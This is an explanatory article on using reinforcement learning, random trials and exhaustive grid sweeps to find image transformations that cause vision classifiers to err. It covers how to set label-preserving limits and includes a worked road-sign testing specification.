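# Reinforcement-learning search over image transformations to test and harden vision classifiers

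## What it means to search for transformations that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as bicycle, motorcycle or lamp. Classifiers became very accurate on standard test photographs during the 2010s, but researchers then found that simple changes to a photograph could easily cause errors. Tilting it by twenty degrees, dimming it, blurring it a little or moving its subject a few pixels to the left may change the network's answer, even though a person still names the object at once. The numbers that specify such a change, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a blur, are its transformation parameters. Nobody can tell by inspecting a network which values, alone or in combination, will cause an error, so finding them is a search problem. Reinforcement learning, a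 branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, is one way to run that search, and there are several simpler alternatives.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer produces one score per category. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the label as the category with the largest score. The softmax function turns the scores into confidences, which are positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for bicycle, motorcycle and tricycle become confidences of about 66%, 24% and 10%.

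Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, recommends keeping a classifier's confidences even when only the label is needed, so that later decisions can weigh them against how harmful a mistake would be. A search for transformations that fool the classifier can also use the confidences, because they change before the label does. However, they are a poor guide to the chance that the label is right. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated an older experiment with unrecognisable images on modern networks, and the networks gave wrong answers with near-certain confidence. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, was the easiest to fool.

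Loss is a single number, computed from the network's confidences, that measures how badly the network did on an image whose correct label is known. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct category. A confidence of 66% gives a loss of 0.42, a confidence of 20% gives 1.61, and the loss grows without limit as the confidence nears zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, while a search for harmful transformations keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

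An object detector has a larger job. It returns a set of boxes, each with a category and a confidence, so that one street photograph may yield four cars and a cyclist. Fooling a classifier means flipping one answer, whereas hiding a car from an object detector means defeating every box that would otherwise cover it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives this as a reason why object detectors are harder targets: the attack has to succeed in several boxes at different scales. (People also say "detector" for a program that flags a kind of image, such as AI-generated ones. That program is a classifier with two labels.)

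### The task as a formula

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, wrote the search down for rotations and shifts. With any set of transformation parameters in place of theirs, it reads:

**maximise L(f(T(x; s)), y) over all s in S**

The expression unpacks from the inside. Let x be a photograph of a bicycle leaning on a wall. The setting s is a pair of numbers, an angle and a brightness factor, so s = (20°, 0.7) means "turn the picture by twenty degrees and multiply every pixel value by 0.7". T is the code that makes the change, and T(x; s) is the altered photograph. The classifier f turns it into confidences. The correct label y is "bicycle", and L is the loss. S is the search space, here every angle from −30° to 30° with every brightness factor from 0.7 to 1.3. Some invented figures show what a searcher might meet:

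| Angle | Brightness factor | Confidence in "bicycle" | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 92% | 0.08 | bicycle |
| 20° | 1.0 | 71% | 0.34 | bicycle |
| 0° | 0.7 | 80% | 0.22 | bicycle |
| 20° | 0.7 | 31% | 1.17 | motorcycle |

A tester who tried these two changes separately would have passed this classifier.

Loss is only a proxy for error, so a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose an image belongs to the first of three categories. Confidences of 40%, 30% and 30% give the right label and a loss of 0.92, while 45%, 55% and 0% give a wrong label and a loss of 0.80. A careful search therefore records the label at every trial as well as trying to increase the loss.

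The limits on S determine whether an error counts. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) requires every setting in S to be label-preserving, meaning that a person would still give the altered image its original label. If S allowed a brightness factor of zero, the search would return a black image and count it as a success. The formula doesn't prevent this, so a person has to set the limits. T also has to be defined. Rotation has a standard formula, but snow and haze do not. For these, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the same structure of image plus parameter and proposes learning T from data.

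Much of the research on fooling classifiers instead studies pixel-level adversarial examples, in which every pixel may change a little, independently of its neighbours, as long as the total change stays below a small bound. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels then has 268,203 numbers to adjust, compared with two in the bicycle example. The bound ensures that the altered image looks like the original, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that an image can also look similar and still exceed the bound. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but shifts nearly every edge in the picture, so it counts as a large change pixel by pixel, and a pixel-level search never considers it. They also found that training a network to resist pixel-level changes does not make it resist rotations and shifts. Unlike pixel-level examples, which have to be crafted deliberately, rotation and darkening also happen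 without an attacker, when a camera tilts or evening falls.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

The standard way to grade a classifier is to compute its average loss on a fixed test set, (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), or the share of images it labels correctly. Shu and colleagues instead average each image's highest loss over the search space, which in the notation above is (1/N) Σ max L(f(T(xᵢ; s)), yᵢ). The corresponding accuracy measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation tried.

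These figures can differ widely. Suppose a classifier misclassifies each image in a test set at exactly one of a hundred settings. Testing one random setting per image would give about 99% accuracy, while testing all hundred and counting any failure as an error would give zero. Real gaps can be nearly as wide. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Engstrom and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% when they tried a grid of small rotations and shifts on every image.

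Shu and colleagues defend measuring the worst case with a driving example. On a million ordinary road images and one with a baby in front of the car, a program that always keeps driving scores almost perfectly on average. This is a good argument for rare events with grave consequences. It is weaker where S contains combinations that never occur in use, because a single such combination can make an image count as a failure even though the model would classify it correctly in practice. A tester needs both the average and worst-case scores, and needs to know which settings produced the worst case.

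Measured worst-case accuracy also depends on the search. A search can miss settings that cause errors, so the measured figure is always equal to or higher than the true one, and a less thorough search can make a fragile model look robust. The choice between random trials, a full grid and a learning agent can therefore affect the measured accuracy as well as convenience.

Newer architectures have not removed the weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured ImageNet accuracy under the worst of a set of small shifts and found that vision transformers still lose accuracy, with the plain ViT losing the most when the shift imitates a camera moving sideways. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) asked models that handle both text and images whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. The models failed systematically, and including worked examples in the prompt made the stronger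 ones answer yes too often. That task is related to classification but different, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose reasoning the study examined. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reviewed defences for large vision models and concluded that their evaluations cover only a limited range of attacks.

### Gradients or answers only

How a search proceeds depends on the searcher's access to the model. With full access to the weights (white-box access), the searcher can compute a gradient, provided T is also differentiable. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change of angle or brightness raises the loss fastest. With black-box access, the searcher can only send an image and read the model's answer, an exchange called a query. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the searcher sees the confidences, from decision-based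 attacks, in which the searcher sees only the label. It also describes grey-box cases in between, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

A tester who owns the model can compute its gradients but may still do better without them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss over rotations and shifts has so many separate peaks that gradient steps often stopped on a low one. Shu and colleagues made their images with 3D rendering software and assumed that no gradient through it was available. Black-box methods therefore dominate this kind of search even when the tester has full access to the model, and their efficiency is naturally measured in queries to the model. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

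### Reinforcement learning in terms of one photograph

In the bicycle example, the **agent** is the program that picks the settings. Its **environment** is whatever responds to those choices, here the transformation code and the classifier. At each step the agent receives a **state**, a description of the current situation, such as the current image and the classifier's latest confidences. It then takes an **action**, such as turning the picture five degrees further or darkening it by a tenth, and receives a **reward**, a number that it learns to increase. Here the reward is usually the loss or the drop in confidence. The **policy** is the rule that leads from state to action. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a function π with action a = π(z), where z is the agent's internal state. An **episode** is one run that starts with the unaltered photograph and ends when the classifier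 gives a wrong label or the agent runs out of steps.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also defines value as the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. An effective agent chooses actions by value rather than immediate reward. In the table, for example, the first step, dimming the photograph, raises the loss by only 0.14 but leads to a state from which a rotation flips the label.

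Kulkarni (2018), in *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks*, gives a complete small example, although its actions brighten blocks of pixels instead of setting transformation parameters. The state is the image plus the class confidences, and each episode allows up to fifteen changes. The agent gains 10 points for flipping the label, loses 0.1 for every change, and loses 1 if the label is still the same after all fifteen, so short successful attacks score highest. At first the agent acts at random 90% of the time to discover what works, and Kulkarni lowers that share by ten percentage points after every 300 images.

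If the agent chooses an angle and a brightness in a single step that ends the episode, it has no sequence of actions to plan, and reinforcement learning becomes another way to search a two-dimensional space. It is more useful if the trained policy also works on new photographs, because the computation spent on training is then shared across many images.

### Who runs such searches

People who test their own models want a list of failures they can repair, with the settings that produced each one, such as a dark and tilted picture. Huang and colleagues distinguish such testing from verification, which returns a proof or a counterexample but struggles with large networks. Testing runs many cases to find bugs or to support an argument that the system is fit for use. Academic attackers more often report the number of queries used and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images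 for which the search finds an error. Their work helps expose weak defences. According to NIST, the field has repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke. But a wider search space also raises the success rate, so readers should check the limits on the search before looking at that rate.

Others want to avoid cameras. In August 2026 TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* reported an attempt to confuse Flock cameras, which record passing vehicles. The researcher, Swearingen, told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that the search was now for one pattern that works across many models. That goal is far harder than a tester's because a printed pattern has to work unchanged on models its designer may never have queried, while a tester may look for a different bad setting on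 each image.

As far as is known, fraudsters work by hand. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. This supports testing against ordinary transformations, but not the idea that real attackers already need a learning agent to find them.

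### From Manitest to the first learning agents

In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead asked how small a transformation can be and still change the label. Their method lays a grid over the transformation parameters and starts at the original image. It then queries the classifier at grid points in order of distance from that image, stopping at the first new label. Distance is the accumulated change in the image along the path, so rotations and shifts can be measured on the same scale. Two classifiers of handwritten digits had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% but scored 1.7 and 2.1 for tolerance of shifts, a difference not apparent from their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs with average or lower scores, the smallest label-changing transformation was hardly visible. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they intended the method for about six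 at most.

Engstrom and colleagues fixed the limits first, then searched for the highest loss within them. *AutoAugment* (2018) used reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to choose image transformations for training data. A recurrent network picked the operations, their probabilities and their strengths in ten steps. The reward was accuracy on held-out images, so the agent looked for transformations that helped the classifier instead of ones that harmed it. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) reports that AutoAugment's gains were 0.4% and 1.3% on two standard datasets, and that RandAugment, a later method with no search, did as well or better.

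Kulkarni's agent followed in November 2018. At the strongest of three change sizes, it flipped 91.3% of labels on handwritten digits, compared with 4.4% for random choices. On CIFAR-10, it flipped 53.2%, compared with 16.6%. The agent had learned, for instance, that brightening a few blocks to the left of a 1 turns it into a 7. The margin is large, but the baseline is weak because it made only one random attempt per image, and the comparison did not count the queries used for training. One pass over 5,000 training images, with up to fifteen changes each, takes up to 75,000 queries. That many queries would allow fifteen more single-change trials on each of the 5,000 test images.

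About a year later, Shu and colleagues used a learning agent to change lighting and viewpoint. They described their work as the first to use reinforcement learning for black-box attacks, but Kulkarni's paper came earlier, though it altered pixels rather than the scene. In December 2019, *Adversarial AutoAugment* reversed AutoAugment's aim by using a policy that searches for transformations the network handles poorly while the network is still training on them. This policy chose more shifts, shears and rotations than AutoAugment, which had concentrated on colour changes.

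## Choosing the transformations and setting their limits

Before running a search, the tester has to decide which kinds of change to include and how far each may go.

### Families of transformations

Geometric changes move pixels around. If the code rotates an image by an angle θ and then shifts it by (a, b) pixels, a pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

**(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)**

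With θ = 30° and no shift, a pixel 16 places to the right of the centre lands at about (13.9, 8.0). Since 13.9 is not a whole number, the code blends neighbouring pixels, so nearly every rotation also blurs the image slightly. Scaling multiplies u and v by a common factor. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 images and 24 for their ImageNet images.

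Changes of colour and light alter the values of pixels but not their positions. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) give a formula for each change in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. They add a number to the hue (a colour's position on the colour wheel) and multiply the saturation (its vividness, where zero is grey). They add a number to every pixel value to change brightness, and multiply every pixel value to change contrast. They then clip the results to the range 0 to 1. By these definitions, the "brightness factor" in the bicycle example changes contrast, so a specification should give the formula as well as the name.

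Other transformations imitate poor image quality. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, and gave an everyday cause for most of them. Low light produces Gaussian noise, a fast-moving camera produces motion blur, and enlarging a low-resolution image produces pixelation. The other types include JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog.

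Three-dimensional changes alter the scene before the camera records it. Hendrycks and Dietterich imitate small changes of viewpoint by tilting the flat picture, which cannot reveal the hidden side of an object. Rendering software can show that side, and it adds the positions of lamps and cameras as parameters. A tester can also chain several transformations from any of these families.

The conditions in which the classifier will work should determine which transformations to use. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, chose theirs using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision. For each transformation, they identified which part of the process it affects (such as the light source, the object or the camera), which property it changes, and how. Defocus blur, for example, changes the camera's focus. Of 50 transformations from ImageNet-C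 and a software library, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They then kept one per checklist entry, which left eight.

Keeping only one transformation per hazard saves work but can miss failures. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found that people coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, which look similar, but the networks did worse on Gaussian noise at high levels.

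### Keeping the label

A change can preserve an image's label and still look fake. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires both that the change preserve the label and that people find the altered image about as real as an untouched one. An attacker who has to get past a human moderator must meet both conditions, but a tester usually needs only to preserve the label, because a classifier still has to handle a photograph taken in fog, even though it may look odd.

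In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) justified an early colour-shift attack by arguing from psychology that people tend to name objects by shape rather than colour, so a purple frog should still count as a frog. The attack converts a photograph to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue components. It shifts the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and keeps the value fixed. It makes up to 1,000 attempts per image, starting with hue alone and allowing larger saturation shifts in later attempts. The attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG16, an older convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt alone fooled the network on more than 14% of images.

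The argument is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, but it fails when the label depends on colour, as with traffic lights or ripe fruit. Keeping the value fixed is also a weak safeguard. Pure blue and pure yellow have the same value, but yellow looks much lighter, so a hue shift can turn readable blue lettering on white into yellow lettering that is hard to see.

Fazlija and colleagues later ran this attack on ImageNet photographs and asked 74 people to rate how real the images looked, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images averaged −1.06 and the untouched ones 0.92. The changes were easy to notice, but the ratings don't measure whether people could still name the objects.

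Hu and colleagues measured label preservation directly. About 2,000 people saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers then sorted the altered images by visible change, computed as one minus visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. A change of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means total loss. They set each limit at the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

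On ImageNet photographs, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur but 0.48 for colour jitter, a random mixture of colour changes. For frost, it was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. A tester therefore can't reuse these limits for other images. The tester also needs to measure new limits for other labels, because recognising a car takes less detail than telling one speed-limit sign from another.

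These limits are also averages, so a few images may become unreadable at an amount of change that leaves most images readable. Because a worst-case search is likely to pick out those few, people need to check the failures it returns as well as a sample of images beforehand.

### Severity levels and similarity measures

ImageNet-C offers ready-made limits, with five severity levels for each type of corruption, but some are too severe. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Fazlija and colleagues used level-5 images to catch inattentive participants, assuming that anyone paying attention would notice the alteration. If a search space includes level-5 images, the search will find failures that retraining should not be expected to fix.

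Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond what people tolerate, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach that limit. Shen and colleagues divided the scale of visible change into 40 equal bins and found that ImageNet-C's images filled only 33% to 59% of them, depending on the corruption. It had almost no Gaussian noise images in the milder half of the scale. Two networks that scored almost the same on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise scored differently when the researchers tested them across the whole scale.

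For a search, then, it is best to treat the five levels as reference points on a continuous range, but equal steps along that range can change an image's appearance by unequal amounts. Shen and colleagues found that evenly spread settings for two types of noise produced few mildly altered images, so a tester may need to space the values more closely at the mild end.

Similarity measures would be cheaper than asking people, but each misjudges some changes. Pixel distance is the simplest, but it exaggerates shifts as well as rotations. If a pattern of black and white vertical stripes, each three pixels wide, is shifted sideways by three pixels, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, except at the border. This is the largest pixel change possible, yet a person sees the same stripes. By comparison, Hsiung and colleagues limit pixel-level changes on CIFAR-10 to 8/255,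 about 3% of the full range.

VIF matches human opinion more closely, but it suits noise, blur and colour changes, not geometric ones. CIEDE2000 measures colour differences specifically, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes it as a good match for the differences people perceive. CIEDE2000 doesn't measure whether an object is still recognisable, though.

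Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures with people's ratings of how realistic altered images looked. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely reached a correlation above 0.3, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. GPT-4o, a multimodal model since replaced by newer ones, did better as a first screen. It flagged roughly 90% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 29% of those from the subtlest. Screening a full set of 2,966 images cost about $5, compared with £215 for a study with human participants. These comparisons all concern realism, so a tester would have to compare the model's labels with people's before using such a screen for labels.

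### Why order matters in a chain

Suppose a chain multiplies pixel values by 1.3 and also subtracts 0.2. If it multiplies first, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.17, which the code clips to 1.0, and the subtraction then gives 0.8. If it subtracts first, the same pixel becomes 0.7 and then 0.91. Clipping can also permanently destroy detail. When the multiplication comes first, a neighbouring pixel of 0.8 also ends at 0.8, so any edge between the two disappears.

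Hsiung and colleagues searched over the order of the transformations as well as their settings. They combined hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, which can be applied in 120 orders. Their method adjusts each setting by gradient steps. To choose the order, it keeps a table with a weight for each transformation at each position and uses these weights to build a blended image. It then follows the gradient to raise the weights that increase the loss, and reads an order off the table. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified 76.1% of unaltered images correctly. This fell to 31.2% when the attack shuffled the order at random and to 20.6% when it learned the order.

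Much of that fall in accuracy comes from the choice of limits. Hsiung and colleagues kept rotation within 10° and saturation and contrast within 30% of normal, but let hue vary across the whole colour wheel. Hue shifts alone caused nearly half of the total fall, lowering accuracy to 50.9%. A tester who thinks an image of an orange should not keep its label when the orange turns blue would set a tighter hue limit and find a much smaller fall.

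An attacker who edits image files can apply transformations in any order, so a security test should search over the order too. Ordinary camera faults mostly follow the order in which an image is formed, starting with the object's position and lighting, then lens blur, sensor noise and file compression. Fixing that order makes the search smaller and avoids failures that no camera would produce. In either case, the tester has to have people check images that have gone through the whole chain, because several changes that are harmless alone can together make an image unreadable.

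### Failures that come from the test code

Rotating an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The lost content might cause errors, and so might the black corners, which the training images may not have included. To test whether lost content was the cause, they trained and tested networks on images surrounded by a black margin wide enough that nothing was lost. Worst-case accuracy rose only from 3% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 31% to 15% on ImageNet, so lost content does not explain the failures.

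The filling does affect accuracy, though, which dropped significantly when they trained a network with black corners and tested it with mirrored ones, or the reverse. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) acknowledges a similar mismatch in one of its tests, which shrank each photograph and placed it inside a larger image, a step not used in training the networks.

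Repeating each failing setting with different filling, such as black, a mirror image and, if possible, real background from a larger photograph, shows whether the filling caused the error. An error that occurs only with black corners is a fault of the test, unless the deployed system also produces black corners. The same kind of check works for other side effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a failure under "noise" may be partly due to compression. Saving the unaltered image in the same way and classifying it again shows whether compression alone causes the error.

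Careless handling of borders can also hide failures. Some test code shifts images cyclically, so pixels that leave on one side return on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) examined networks designed to withstand cyclic shifts. A realistic one-pixel shift, in which new scenery enters at the edge, could still fool these networks 11% of the time, and a cyclic test would have missed those errors.

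### A specification for a road-sign classifier

Suppose a detector finds road signs in video from a car's camera, crops each one and resizes the crop to 64 by 64 pixels, and a classifier then names the sign. A round sign is typically 48 pixels wide in the resized crop. The ranges below are illustrative starting points, which a tester would adjust to footage from the actual camera.

| Parameter | Range | Why it varies | Why the range stops there |
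|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | Posts lean and cameras tilt | Large turns can change the meaning of an arrow |
| Horizontal shift | −6 to 6 pixels | The detector's box is off-centre | A round sign still fits in the image |
| Vertical shift | −6 to 6 pixels | A second plate below the sign pulls the box down | As above |
| Brightness factor (multiplies pixel values) | 0.4 to 1.3 | Dusk, shade and low sun | Higher factors wash out pale signs |
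| Gaussian blur (standard deviation) | 0 to 1.5 pixels | Distant signs are enlarged, and windscreens get wet | With more blur, a 3 starts to look like an 8 |
| JPEG quality | 30 to 95 | The camera compresses its video | Stronger compression breaks up the digits |

The code applies the changes in the order the table lists them. It starts with a wider piece of the video frame, equivalent to 96 pixels across, and trims it to 64 after the rotation and shifts, so that real background fills the corners. The table omits hue because colour is part of a road sign's meaning. It also omits size because the system resizes every sign, so distance shows up mainly as blur.

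ImageNet-C's levels would be a poor source for the last three ranges. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of that work, found that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict results on larger ones. Road-sign images are nearly as small as 32 by 32 pixels.

To check the ranges, the tester can set each parameter to either its minimum or its maximum, which gives 64 combinations. Applied to 30 different signs, these produce 1,920 images, which one person can label in a little over two hours at four seconds each. Participants should choose from the classifier's full list of signs, since "sign or no sign" would be too easy. If they often choose wrongly at one end of a range, the tester narrows that range. This check covers only a tiny part of the space, since even ten values per parameter would give a million combinations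 for each sign. People therefore still have to look at the failures the search finds elsewhere in the space.

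## When every combination can be tried, and when it cannot

With only three transformation parameters, a tester can often try every combination on a reasonably fine grid. This finds failures and also shows how many of them a search that uses less compute would have missed.

### A sweep of 775 settings

Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of rotations up to 30° either way and shifts up to a tenth of the image's width. They used 31 angles, two degrees apart, and five evenly spaced shifts along each axis, which on ImageNet were 0, 12 or 24 pixels either way. The grid has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings per photograph, and the sweep's result is the worst-case accuracy over all of them.

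The networks were ordinary convolutional networks of the time, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues also ran searches that needed less computation, within the same limits. Worst-of-10 draws ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random setting.

| Search | Settings tried per image | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
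|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 0 | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random setting | 1 | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Gradient search | 200 | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Full sweep | 775 | 26% | 3% | 31% |

The accuracy figures are out of date because newer networks have replaced the ones tested. The comparison between searches is still useful because the other searches' results can be checked against those of the exhaustive sweep.

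On CIFAR-10, the network was right 61% of the time at a random setting, yet almost every image had at least one setting that caused an error. Sweeping shifts alone left 66% accuracy and sweeping angles alone left 25%, while sweeping both together left 3%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 60%, 45% and 31%.

### Why ten random trials beat 200 gradient steps

On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 lowered accuracy about four-fifths as much as the sweep did, while trying about 1% as many settings. The gradient search tried twenty times as many settings as worst-of-10 but lowered accuracy no more than a single random setting did.

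Gradient search can miss errors because the loss has many separate peaks, a lot of them too low to cause an error. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.5 at 6°, 0.2 at 10° and 2.1 at 14°, where the label flips. A gradient search that starts at 3° climbs to the small peak at 6° and stops there, because the loss falls on both sides. A sweep still reaches 14°. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

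Gradient searches work well on pixel-level changes, where earlier research found that they consistently reach a high loss. This is probably partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust, so some change usually still raises the loss. With only an angle and two shifts to adjust, a search has fewer ways to escape a low local maximum.

The angles that cause errors are also scattered. Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle at which the network misclassified each of 50 ImageNet photographs, and found separate bands of errors with correct answers in between. A tester therefore can't check −30°, 0° and 30° and assume the angles between them are safe. Most images failed at only a small number of the 775 settings, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. Random trials quickly expose an image that fails at a fifth of its settings, but often miss one that fails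 at only three or four.

A weak search can hide a difference in robustness between models. On MNIST, the ordinary network kept 80% accuracy under the gradient search and a network trained to resist pixel-level changes kept 81%, so the two looked equally robust. Under the full sweep, accuracy fell to 26% for the ordinary network and 1% for the other.

### Checking whether the grid is fine enough

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same 775-point grid and confirmed that gradient search often misses transformations that cause errors. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 89% under gradient search but 64% when every point on the grid was tried.

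They then tested the grid by increasing it from 775 settings to 7,500 (10 × 10 × 75). Across nine combinations of dataset and training method, the finer grid lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, for instance, one network's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.7%. For these networks, 775 settings were therefore enough to find most of the errors found with 7,500.

The check covered only networks that Yang and colleagues had already trained on difficult rotations and shifts (worst-of-10 training), so it doesn't show how much a coarse grid misses on an ordinary network. That hardly matters on CIFAR-10, because the coarse grid had already cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 3%. It could matter more on ImageNet, where the ordinary network's accuracy was still 31%.

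A tester can repeat this check with little computation by halving every step. Five shifts per axis become nine and 31 angles become 61, which makes 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 settings. The new grid contains all the old points, so the tester can reuse the first 775 results, and the measured worst-case accuracy cannot rise. If it barely falls, the coarser grid is probably good enough for comparing models.

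### How quickly the count grows

The size of a sweep is the product of the number of values for each parameter. With m values for each of d parameters, the number of settings per image is

**N = mᵈ**

A search over angle, two shifts, size, brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG quality has nine parameters. At 100 values each, they give 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ versions of one photograph. Classifying them all at 1,000 images a second would take about 32 million years.

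That speed is a reasonable round figure. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) sent images in batches to networks on a laptop with a graphics card. VGG-19, a large classifier, took 5.9 milliseconds per image (about 170 images a second), and a small network that steers a car took 0.17 milliseconds (about 5,900 a second).

The number of possible chains of transformations also depends on their order. Suppose a tester applies three different transformations out of 15, one after another, each at one of ten strengths. There are 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ordered choices and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of strengths, so each photograph has 2.73 million versions. Testing every version of 10,000 photographs would take 316 days. Fixing the order of the transformations divides the count by six and shortens the test to 53 days.

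| Search space | Settings per image | Time for one image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues' grid | 775 | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Six road-sign parameters, 5 values each | 15,625 | 16 seconds | 1.8 days |
| Six road-sign parameters, 10 values each | 1 million | 17 minutes | 116 days |
| Chains of 3 from 15, 10 strengths each | 2.73 million | 46 minutes | 316 days |
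| Nine parameters, 100 values each | 10¹⁸ | 32 million years | 320 billion years |

Faster hardware extends an exhaustive search only slightly. At 100 values per parameter, a machine 100 times faster can cover just one more parameter in the same time. Halving every step size multiplies the number of combinations by about 8 for three parameters and by about 500 for nine.

The price and duration of each trial matter as well as the number of trials. Pei and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services, which at the time charged $0.001 per query and took between half a second and one second to answer. At that price, the 775-point sweep of 10,000 photographs would cost $7,750. At Google's response time of 0.9 seconds, the sweep would take 81 days if the tester sent one image at a time.

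Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) met the same limit in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. Their program searches for the most typical view of an object, such as the upright one, before passing the image to a classifier. They say that it can try every option when there are only eight rotations, but that an exhaustive search is infeasible for continuous changes or several parameters, such as a two-parameter colour change. A tester could sweep a 20 by 20 grid of colour settings in under a second, since it has only 400 points, but their program has to run large models on every candidate and repeat the search for each new image.

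Many benchmarks limit the number of test images by changing one thing at a time. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) placed objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 kinds of background to make 33,000 test images. It then added 11 variants of each image: four sizes, two viewpoints, two mirror images, one shift, one crop and one rotation. That gives 12 versions of each image, including the original, whereas trying every combination would take 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480. However, changing one thing at a time can't find an image that is misclassified only when it is both shifted and rotated.

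A tester with a large search space can use a full sweep on a small sample. With six parameters at ten values each, sweeping 100 road signs takes about 28 hours, compared with 116 days for 10,000. The tester can then run random trials or a learning agent on the same 100 signs and count how many of the classifier failures found in the sweep each method finds. This is a fairer test of reinforcement learning than a comparison with one random attempt per image. However, a method that does well with six parameters may do badly with nine.

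### Failures between grid points

A sweep can also miss failures within its own limits. If a network fails only between 10.5° and 11°, a sweep in two-degree steps tests 10° and 12° and misses the failure. A failing band half a degree wide, placed at random, contains one of the tested angles one time in four. With three parameters, a randomly placed failing region that spans a quarter of a step along each parameter contains a tested combination one time in 64.

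Real networks have narrow failures. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* found that moving a pattern by a single pixel could change a network's output completely, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet grid used 12-pixel steps.

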